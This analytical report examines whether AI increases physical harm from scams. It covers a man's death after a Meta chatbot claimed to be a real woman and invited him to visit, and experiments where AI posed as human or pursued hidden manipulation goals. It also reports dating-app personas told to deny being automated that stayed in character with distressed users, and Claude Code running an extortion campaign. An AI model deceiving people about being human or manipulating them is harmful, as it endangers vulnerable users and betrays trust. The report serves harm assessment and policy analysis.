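The clearest evidence of AI in any of these cases comes from a death that involved no scammer, that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* reports that he had a stroke at 68 and later struggled with cognitive difficulties. He had been exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta developed with Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Meta’s flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, published in August 2025, reports that he began packing that March to visit a friend in New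 York City, which alarmed his wife because he no longer knew anyone there.

The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting* reports that a chatbot repeatedly told an elderly man it was a real woman, gave him an address and asked whether to greet him with a hug or a kiss. He hurried out in the dark with a wheeled suitcase to catch a train. A tracking device placed him near a Rutgers University car park shortly after 9:15 p.m., and then at a hospital emergency room. He had fallen and was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, according to the Reuters passage in FlowingData's *Chasing a fictitious chatbot* (2025). He had severe head and neck injuries and died three days later.

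Meta declined to discuss the circumstances. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that the company said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be. Meta's statement did not address the chatbot's claim to be a real person.

The man would not have been rushing to a train that night without the chatbot's invitation, and his family had tried to keep him at home. The chatbot was not the only cause of his fall, because he was in his seventies and had had a stroke, which already put him at risk of falling.

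The quality of the evidence about AI varies sharply from case to case:

| Case | Physical outcome | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue, New Jersey, 2025 | Death after a fall | Documented: messages from a chatbot that Meta made |
| Del Mastro, California, 2026 | No injury | Suspected: she recognised her daughter's voice |
| DeStefano, Arizona, 2023 | No injury; she feared abduction | Suspected: she recognised her daughter's voice |
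| Student from Hong Kong, 2026 | Isolated abroad, no injury | Absent: she staged the scenes with props |
| Toland-Hall, Ohio, 2024 | Shot dead | Absent from accounts; callers unidentified |
| Dating-app victims, Medellín, 2023 | Several deaths | Absent from the embassy's warning |
| Exposto, Malaysia, 2014 | Arrest and a death sentence, later overturned | Absent: predates conversational models |

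Incident databases can blur these differences. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* calls Billie a "purported" chatbot that "allegedly" assured Wongbandue it was real, and the Del Mastro entry hedges in much the same way. But Wongbandue's family had the messages and Meta had built the bot, while in the Del Mastro case there was only a voice on a phone.

Wongbandue's death shows that a chatbot's messages alone can lead someone to make a dangerous journey. No person decided to lure him, and nobody was waiting at the address. The case was not a scam, because nobody was trying to take his money.

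Billie invited Wongbandue to visit, which a human romance scammer would usually avoid. If scammers hand more of their conversations to chatbots without reading them closely, some victims could set out to meet people who do not exist, even though the scammers never wanted them to travel.

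## What AI adds in experiments and observed misuse

Wongbandue's case can't show whether a human writer would have persuaded him to travel as easily as the chatbot did. To find out how much AI adds, researchers have to compare how people respond to chatbots and to human writers, and very few have done this for anything resembling a scam. Much of the other evidence comes from AI companies' reports on criminals they have caught using their products.

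### The seven-day trust experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI system could win people's trust as well as a human who used the same scam methods. They recruited 36 volunteers through the first author's university. Four took part only in a pilot, 32 enrolled in the main study and 22 finished it. Those 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

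The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system that the researchers had set up to pass as human. The AI's replies came mainly from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers learned only at the end that one partner was an AI.

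Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks and moved gradually from light conversation to more personal subjects. The conversations stayed friendly rather than romantic, and the rules allowed only text. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

The volunteers trusted the AI more, as measured by the overall trust score (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and could more easily be due to chance on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085). When asked, 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people) installed the AI's app and 18% (about 4) installed the human's.

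Neither partner asked anyone to meet or travel. The study came closest to this in one questionnaire item, on whether the volunteer would be certain that the partner would turn up if they made plans to meet. The item was part of the reliability scale, on which the AI's lead was not statistically significant.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

With 22 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who installed the app runs from about 27% to 65% when the AI asked and from 7% to 39% when the human asked. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many of the four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. An exact McNemar test, which compares yes-or-no answers from the same people, gives p = 0.03 if all four did, 0.07 if three did and 0.18 if none did.

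According to the researchers, the ten people who withdrew lacked time or interest. Each volunteer chatted with both partners, so each withdrawal removed one person from both sides of the comparison. But those who stayed may have enjoyed the chats more, which would raise both rates. If the ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been about 31% and 13%.

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app. The AI recommended a productivity app and had said two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve it, so installing the app was a favour to an acquaintance. Part of the gap may come from the app or the story. Using the same app and story for both partners would have removed this doubt.

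The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training over two days. Gressel and colleagues point out that the partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone doing forced labour, so they probably performed worse than a syndicate's workers. AI outperformed beginners in the experiment, but it is unknown whether it would outperform an experienced scammer.

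Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so some of the extra trust may reflect more time spent talking. A scammer would benefit either way from a conversation partner that people want to keep talking to.

Both requests were easier to accept in the trial than they would be in real life. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the AI never had to win over a stranger who was not expecting a message. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave volunteers good reason to think a recommended app was safe. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more used to digital technology than many scam victims, and newer models are much more capable than those in the trial. These points affect the size of the rates more than the comparison between the partners.

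When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the partners must have differed in ways people could notice. Some volunteers had suspected the AI during the week but accepted its explanations.

Later work has cited the result with fewer reservations. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) calls it "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators" at building trust over time and getting people to comply. Readers of a paper about fraud will take "human operators" to mean scammers, but no scammers took part in the study.

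### Experiments on scam emails and synthetic voices

Phishing emails try to make the reader open a harmful link or give away information. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%) opened a link, which led to a page explaining the study. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

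The study had no emails written by people, so it shows that AI-written emails can work but not that they work better. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also tested only whether they would open a link, not whether they would pay.

Evidence on voices is thinner. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard 10- to 15-second clips from the openings of scam calls and judged whether each speaker was human or AI. They did worse than chance. The AI clips came from a commercial text-to-speech system and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew.

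The listeners were therefore in a different situation from Deborah Del Mastro, who believed she was hearing her own daughter. Knowing the real voice should help a parent recognize a clone, but being frightened probably doesn't. No experiment here measures how these effects balance out, or whether a cloned voice makes people more likely to pay or leave the house than an actor's voice would. INTERPOL writes that criminals can make a highly convincing clone from ten seconds of audio, but it cites a press release from Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, and the claim is about how easy cloning is, not how victims respond.

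### Experiments on persuasion

Some of the best-designed evidence concerns ordinary persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and gave it only the goal in another. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

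The researchers then asked participants for a commitment in principle and for one involving money. They found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and that results differed between subjects and countries. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. The experiments compared the model with cards, so they can't show whether a human manipulator would have done better.

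*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has a stronger human comparison than the trust experiment, which used university staff with six hours of training. In the paper's fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with a professional canvassing firm to persuade people to give to charity. The researchers told the model to rely on concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and concluded that AI's advantage in changing attitudes also extends to real behaviour. But using true information to persuade someone to support a real charity is very different from deceiving them over several weeks.

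*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. People who learned more from the conversation changed their views more, but were not noticeably more likely to sign. A scam victim's trust in the AI may likewise be a poor predictor of what they will do when it asks them for something.

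None of these experiments measured a physical action. Participants opened links, installed apps, signed petitions or gave money, all on a screen. Ethics explains much of this gap. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't justify causing real harm in experiments on people, so they used small stakes as a stand-in. This works for money, because a small loss resembles a large one, but captivity has no small-scale equivalent.

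### Misuse that AI companies have documented

AI companies can see what criminals type into their products, which experiments can't show. The companies do not see what happens to the target afterwards, and they lose sight of a scam if it moves to another company's model. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are notable and novel rather than typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

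Romance scams recur in observed misuse of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its social media adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks, including a hotel deposit. The promise of a meeting was therefore part of the scam, though OpenAI doesn't mention anyone travelling to one.

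The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI concluded that targeted adverts were a key reason people responded, and that AI-written content did not seem decisive on its own in the operations it studied. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the model. But it is consistent with the company's earlier finding in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the criminals it banned were adding AI to existing methods rather than building new methods around it.

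The same 2026 report describes fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. The scammers used ChatGPT to write in the style of an American lawyer, and one website posed as the FBI's complaint center. Such a scam can reach victims when they are already desperate.

Fake job offers can lead to captivity when the job requires the worker to travel. The physical risk is very different in a task scam, where the victim works online and pays fees to release earnings that do not exist. In June 2025, OpenAI exposed a task scam whose text messages offered implausibly high pay for little work.

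OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the clearest case of the second kind. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of accounts whose operators were probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city with many reported scam compounds. They used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to pose as police officers demanding fines. They also used it to advertise jobs in the city for "chatters", promising recruits a flight, food, lodging and papers to work legally.

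Other users in the network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to run scams. OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances. Still, the records closely match the debts and fines that survivors described to OHCHR, and they come from inside an operation rather than from people who had escaped.

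This case links a named AI product to the running of what looks like a forced-labour site, but it doesn't show that the product made the captivity possible. A spreadsheet can record fines, and compounds held workers in debt before ChatGPT existed. AI is most likely to have made a difference in the adverts, because a better advert in the reader's own language could persuade someone to board a plane. OpenAI doesn't say how many people answered them.

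None of the company cases described here involve sextortion, and the evidence on it comes from police. INTERPOL says that reports from every region mention AI-generated images in recent sextortion cases, and that trafficked workers in Southeast Asia increasingly use manipulated images for blackmail. It gives no numbers, and its passage on the compounds cites only a news article from April 2024. Criminals can make such images with software that runs on their own computers, which could be one reason AI companies' reports contain little about them.

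### Evidence for fully automated fraud

INTERPOL says AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, from researching victims, stealing login details and entering computer systems to selecting valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing an alarming ransom note. A footnote cites Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) for an example.

The case in that report is a series of computer break-ins followed by blackmail. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. Every stage on INTERPOL's list matches this case, and none involves befriending a person, winning their trust or persuading them to send money.

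The case hardly fits INTERPOL's own definition of financial fraud, which requires deceptive actions, because the threat to the organisations was real and the criminal did have their data. The criminal also gave the software instructions and a preferred method, although the software made many decisions about which data to take and how much to demand. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That description may have encouraged the broader reading, but he was talking about hacking.

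Claude Code drew up plans for making money from the stolen data, including blackmailing individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the criminal blackmailed any of them. This kind of blackmail would resemble sextortion more than romance baiting, because the blackmailer would already have the material and would not need the victim's trust.

The 2025 report covers romance scams, but a human remains in charge of them. Anthropic found a Telegram bot, advertised for romance scams, that wrote emotionally skilful replies for its users to send. It had more than 10,000 monthly users. These were users of the bot, not victims, and some may not have defrauded anyone. The report also covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false identities, but that scheme deceives employers.

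Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 that comes much closer to automated romance fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The apps charged users for messages and matches beyond a set quota. The studio told the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls.

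The number of messages gives a rough idea of how much labour AI replaced. Survivors told OHCHR of working at least 16 hours a day. If each worker sent one message a minute for 16 hours every day, sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 175 workers. Without AI, the studio might have run a smaller business rather than hire or capture that many people.

The studio still needed people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to paid workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Another AI model suggested their replies. The apps took small payments automatically, so nobody had to persuade users to hand over their savings, a task that syndicates keep for their most skilled staff.

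The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed into 2025 knew of no syndicate that had fully automated the trust stage. The dating apps show that by April 2026 a business could hand most of its conversations to AI, at least when the sums were small and no large transfer was needed. Neither source documents AI running a romance-baiting scam from the first message to the loss of someone's savings. Such a scam could exist without appearing in a company report, since criminals can run freely available models on their own machines.

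In a small number of the dating-app conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning noted the harm but the model stayed in character. Anthropic does not say what happened to these users, or whether any set out to meet a match.

### AI's effect at each stage

| Stage | Measured in an experiment | Inferred from documented misuse | Not known |
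|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting workers | Nothing | A Cambodian network used ChatGPT to advertise jobs with flights included | Whether AI-made adverts attract more people |
| First contact | 11% of older volunteers opened a link in an AI-written email | Chatbots and translated messages let scammers reach more people | Whether AI gets more replies than human writers do |
| Trust | 22 volunteers trusted AI more than briefly trained humans | Thousands of AI personas can keep up conversations at once | Whether AI outperforms experienced scammers over months |
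| Extraction | More app installs, petition signatures and donations | Scammers use AI to write pressure messages and forge documents | How much more money victims lose |
| In-person step | Nothing | A chatbot's invitation can lead someone to set out | Whether AI makes scam victims more likely to travel or admit a visitor |
| Injury, captivity or death | Nothing | Scammers used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines | Whether AI changes how often people are hurt |

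The inferences in the third column differ in strength. The dating-app case makes it nearly certain that AI can increase the number of conversations, because Anthropic could count them. The inference about travel is weaker because it rests on one man with cognitive difficulties and a chatbot that no scammer controlled.

Researchers could study the in-person step without putting anyone in danger. Human and AI partners could follow the same plan and story, then invite each volunteer to a staffed room on campus. The researchers would count how many volunteers set out and how many told a friend first. Including experienced salespeople among the human partners would make the test fairer than using only beginners.

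## Whether AI threat models give physical harm too little weight

Nobody has measured whether AI makes scams more likely to injure people, but AI companies already have to decide how hard to guard against that risk. They publish much of what they decide in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they watch for as models become more capable, and in usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the products. A critic can argue that these documents treat scams as a financial problem and so neglect the captivity, violence and suicide that sometimes follow.

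### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which it means harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, four developments call for stronger safeguards. A model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It might stand in for the rare experts who could design new ones. An AI system that people rely on heavily might commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Finally, AI might automate the work of top research teams. Fraud and trafficking are not on the list. Anthropic writes that it also considers other risks important, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns.

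Anthropic has very different procedures for the two groups of risks. For the catastrophic ones, it commits to publishing a report every three to six months that estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has nearly 60 pages on AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes settings, plus an appendix on the subject. For scams, Anthropic publishes accounts of selected cases it has already caught.

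OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also covered persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025 on the grounds that such risks did not fit the criteria. OpenAI now handles them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Most of these measures concern politics, and only the investigations would be likely to catch a scam that persuades a widower to meet a stranger at a hotel. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns.

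OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Hacking prompted the rewrite, because OpenAI's model Astra was close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met that threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower bar. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework's four categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

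OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Taken literally, that describes romance baiting quite well. But its examples are all political: influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three categories, but none yet for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

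OpenAI's category for loss of control includes anything a model does on its own that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It would therefore cover a model that blackmailed a teenager unprompted. If a criminal used the same model to write the same threats, the case would not fit neatly into any of OpenAI's four categories. A model that turns to crime unprompted may be about to do worse, which is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but the teenager would receive the same messages in both.

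GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, describes these company frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the EU's AI Act. Legislators who use a company's list of risks may also leave out the risks it omits.

### What a usage policy prohibits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits nearly every step from a scam to physical harm. Customers may not use its products to facilitate human trafficking, scams, extortion or social engineering, to forge identity or employment documents, or to exploit people because of their age, disability or economic situation. They may not facilitate the sextortion of minors, threaten to share someone's intimate images, promote suicide, or run chatbots that claim to be human.

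Anthropic lists trafficking under illegal activity, scams under fraudulent practices, and threats to share images under cruel or psychologically harmful conduct. No rule deals with the sequence in which a forged contract lures someone to a compound, where captors force them to write to the next victim.

Anthropic had a similar problem with influence operations and fixed it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company gathered them into one new section on deceptive campaigns, in force since 12 November. It applies to commercial as well as political deception, so it covers the dating-app studio whose personas never disclosed that they were automated. The update drew on new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development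 and surveillance.

The update also addresses physical harm through new controls for AI that operates equipment. Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Those controls would apply to a robot arm but not to a message that sends someone to an address.

| Document | Bar for inclusion | Where scams fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Outside; left to the usage policy and other research |
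| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Outside; OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident | Arguably harmful manipulation, though the examples are political |
| Anthropic, *Usage Policy* | None | Prohibited, under several headings |

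A prohibition helps only if the company notices violations. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used filters (Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API), and none flagged any of them. The researchers think the main reason is that the messages look harmless. A request to befriend someone is ordinary, and the harm becomes visible only over weeks. Companies can also find scammers through account records and tips, such as the one that led OpenAI to the network near Poipet, but the filter test shows that they can't rely on reading messages one at a time.

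### The argument and its first premise

The argument that companies underweight physical harm has four steps:

1. Online scams and blackmail cause severe physical harm.
2. AI makes that harm more frequent.
3. AI threat models classify scams as a financial problem.
4. Companies therefore underestimate the total harm and do too little to prevent it.

The first step is the easiest to defend, because autopsies, convictions and survivors' accounts establish that people have died and that captors have tortured workers. The number of victims is less certain. OHCHR cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers in scam operations. If 1% of them suffered a grave injury in a year, a share invented for illustration, that would be 3,000 people, which is within the range that OpenAI calls severe. But compounds held and beat workers before they had ChatGPT, so whether even a large total is an AI risk depends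 on how much of the violence AI adds.

### Levesque's argument about distance

Levesque's *Synthetic Proximity*, a legal article on trafficking, makes the fullest case that AI adds a great deal. Levesque observes that traffickers used to need real closeness to the people they recruited. They had to share a language, know the local customs, look like a credible employer and spend weeks building trust. Anyone who was hard to reach in these ways had some protection, which Levesque calls "protective distance". This distance made recruiting harder and limited whom a trafficker could target.

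Levesque then argues that AI removes each kind of distance. Language models write fluently in dozens of languages, including slang and urban dialects such as Sheng in Kenya. They produce contracts, company websites and professional jargon that even educated people take as signs of legitimacy. They can also hold hundreds of conversations at once, so recruiters are no longer limited by how many people they can talk to themselves. Levesque calls the result "synthetic proximity", the ability to seem close to people the trafficker has no connection to.

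The argument depends on Levesque's claim that AI changes who can become a victim, rather than only making an existing crime cheaper to commit. If that is right, past trafficking is a poor guide to future risk, because criminals can now reach people whom distance used to protect.

The theory is better developed than the evidence for it, much of which comes from neighbouring fields, such as North Korean workers who got jobs at large American companies with invented careers, and Telegram bots that distributed material for the Islamic State. For AI in trafficking, Levesque cites a 2022 investigation by French and Spanish police and INTERPOL into recruitment across several languages. Traffickers in 2022 could hardly have relied on the chatbots that make the argument persuasive today. Levesque concedes that confirmed cases are sparse and explains that investigators don't routinely check whether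 recruiters used AI. The evidence supports that concession better than it supports the article's conclusion that synthetic proximity "already functions as an operational mechanism in documented trafficking cases".

Survivor interviews are also some evidence against the theory. Only five of the 19 people OHCHR interviewed found the job through a cold search. The others found it through someone they trusted, who seldom needed to fake closeness. If AI had doubled the number of cold-search cases and changed nothing else, the total would have risen from 19 to 24, or about 26%. That would be a serious increase, but it would not transform trafficking. However, 19 people are too few to estimate the proportion reliably, and AI could change it by making cold recruitment cheaper.

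AI doesn't remove all the obstacles to getting a recruit abroad. The recruit still needs a passport, a flight and a border officer who lets them through, and somebody has to meet them when they arrive.

### Whether an unmeasured effect should count

AI companies build safeguards against weapons without waiting for anyone to measure the harm, though they could object to doing the same for scams. OpenAI asks whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It says that harms that have never occurred may still need significant safeguards. By the same reasoning, evidence that a model can win strangers' trust while posing as a human might be enough to justify a threat model for scams.

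A company that waits for evidence about engineered pandemics may not get it until one happens. Evidence about scams comes from individual cases, which are terrible for the people involved but leave time to respond. This difference justifies a lower standard of proof for weapons, but not a failure to collect evidence about scams.

Companies consider how much risk AI as a whole adds, and also how much their own models add beyond their competitors' models. The second comparison weakens each company's incentive to act. If one company bans a scammer, the scammer can switch to another company's model or run a downloadable one, so each company can truthfully say that it adds little risk, even if AI as a whole adds a lot. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, regardless of what other developers' models add, but the promise applies to its reports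 on catastrophic risks, which don't have to cover fraud.

### A worked estimate

Another reply is that physical harm usually requires an offender to be there in person. Even if AI writes a million messages, a person still has to carry out the robbery in the car park. An estimate with invented numbers shows how much this requirement matters.

Suppose scammers contact 1,000,000 people and 1% come to trust them. Of those 10,000 people, 2% go to a meeting, which makes 200 meetings. If 5% of the meetings end in harm, 10 people are hurt.

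Now suppose AI lets the same criminals contact ten times as many people and makes each person 2.5 times as likely to trust them. The second figure is roughly the ratio of app installs in the seven-day trust experiment, which is too small to rely on. The number harmed depends on how many meetings the criminals can attend:

| | Without AI | With AI, unlimited meetings | With AI, at most 300 meetings |
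|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| People who trust the scammer | 10,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| People willing to meet | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Meetings that take place | 200 | 5,000 | 300 |
| People harmed | 10 | 250 | 15 |

In general, the expected number of people harmed is

H = h × min(N × t × v, K)

where N is the number of people contacted, t is the share who come to trust the scammer, v is the share of those who are willing to meet, h is the share of meetings that end in harm, and K is the number of meetings the offenders can handle. The term "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets.

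AI adds 240 victims in one version of the model and five in the other. The two versions differ only in K, which nobody has measured. The effect of AI depends on whether criminals are short of targets or short of accomplices. In this model, a gang that already has more willing targets than it can meet gains nothing from AI, while a gang with idle members can use AI to find targets for them.

This simple model could overestimate or underestimate the harm. Ten times as many messages probably won't produce ten times as many trusting people, because some will go to people who have already received several. Some victims who would once have met the scammer may send money instead. But criminals with 5,000 willing targets and time to meet only 300 can pick the wealthiest or most isolated. If that raised the share of meetings ending in harm from 5% to 10%, the capped version would give 30 victims instead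 of 15.

For captivity, K depends on guards, beds and buildings. It limits a single compound in a given month, but the industry can raise it by opening new sites, as it has after raids. AI could also make captives less useful, and syndicates might then leave some beds empty.

### Harm without an accomplice

The limit on meetings doesn't apply to suicide or self-harm after blackmail, because the blackmailer never has to meet the victim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blackmailers threaten 10,000 people and one in 1,000 seriously harms themselves. That is 10 people. If AI lets the blackmailers threaten ten times as many people and the rate stays the same, 100 people seriously harm themselves. Fabricated nude images make it easier to threaten more people.

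The share of victims who harm themselves could also change. If victims of fabricated images found it easier to tell a parent, and the share fell to one in 5,000, the same 100,000 threats would lead to 20 cases, still twice the original number. To cancel a tenfold increase in threats, the risk to each victim would have to fall to a tenth of what it was.

Some victims travel or go into hiding without meeting an offender. Thongbue Wongbandue left home because a chatbot invited him, and no one was waiting for him. The student found in a tent in Utah had isolated himself on a caller's instructions. In such cases the constraint is the hours someone spends directing the victim, not K, and a chatbot can take over that work.

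The argument that AI can't increase the number of offenders is therefore strong for robbery, moderately strong for captivity and weak for blackmail. A single threat model for all scams would miss these differences. A model that started with blackmail would cover the route by which AI can add the most physical harm without extra accomplices.

### Whether hired couriers loosen the limit

Scammers can raise K for one kind of meeting by hiring couriers or, as in the Ohio case, ordering a driver who knows nothing about the crime. A ride-hailing app can send a stranger to almost any address within minutes, so a scammer abroad needs no local accomplice.

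Collecting a package is less dangerous than robbery, though, and most pickups presumably end without violence. In the worked example, courier visits to all 5,000 willing people would cause more harm than the 300 meetings only if more than 15 of the visits, or 0.3%, ended in injury, and the true rate is unknown.

The average loss in the FBI's gold-courier complaints, about $430,000, suggests that scammers send couriers mostly when a lot of money is at stake. Couriers may be scarce, or each pickup may carry a risk of arrest, and either would still limit the use of couriers to some degree. AI might loosen that limit further by helping to recruit them. The network near Poipet used ChatGPT to advertise for "chatters", and an advert for delivery work would be no harder to write, though OpenAI's account of that network doesn't include any.

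For robbery and kidnapping, couriers change little. Those crimes need people who are willing to commit them, and an unsuspecting driver is no substitute.

### Whether companies classify scams as financial

The claim that threat models classify scams as financial loss fits police statistics better than AI companies' documents. Anthropic does put scams under fraud, but it also prohibits trafficking, sextortion of minors and the promotion of suicide, without reference to money. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI leave scams out, rather than classifying them as financial, because no single scam comes close to the scale of harm the frameworks cover.

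It would be more accurate to say that no document connects the acts in these scams. The usage policy covers each act separately, and the frameworks cover none of them, so neither contains an estimate of how many people are hurt when a remote scam moves to a physical place.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Scams that lead to death are plausible and irremediable, but they don't clearly meet all the criteria. They are partly measurable, since researchers have tested whether AI can gain people's trust but not whether it can get them to travel. Their severity is uncertain because AI's share of the harm is unknown.

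OpenAI defines a "net new" outcome as one that nobody could achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, by the same kind of criminal or for the same cost. Romance baiting is not a new crime, since syndicates were already running it with human labour, but AI might make it net new on cost. It would be new for a handful of people to hold as many conversations as a compound of several hundred workers, and the dating-app studio, with its 4,700 AI personas, came some way towards that. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of this kind when it announced that persuasion did not fit its criteria.

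### Many small harms and one large one

AI companies set their thresholds high on purpose. OpenAI says it wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that other safety measures cover lesser harms. So leaving scams out of a framework is not in itself evidence that a company has misjudged them.

Whether a threshold applies to single incidents or to cumulative harm matters as much as how high it is, because a single-incident threshold misses harm spread across many incidents, however large the total. Complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 added up to $893 million in losses, not far below a $1 billion threshold, but there were 22,364 of them. Paul Raffile has counted more than 60 deaths of minors after sextortion since the end of 2021, which would pass a threshold of 50 deaths, but the victims died one at a time, and AI's role in most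 of the cases is unknown.

Whether this gives physical harm too little weight depends on how a company should compare rare disasters with frequent smaller harms. An attack with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people (again, invented numbers) has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as 100 separate killings and suicides. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should worry about both equally. There are good reasons to worry more about the attack, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments and leave no chance to learn from a first mistake. But there is also reason to give the separate deaths extra weight, because they are already happening and a company can test whether its safeguards reduce them.

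Readers can't tell from these documents how much weight companies give scams in practice. A company's threat-intelligence team might spend more hours on fraud than its framework implies, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in them how many people work on each type of threat. The documents do establish a difference in accountability. If Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons proved weaker than it had reported, readers could compare the failure with a published risk assessment, but there is no published estimate for scams.

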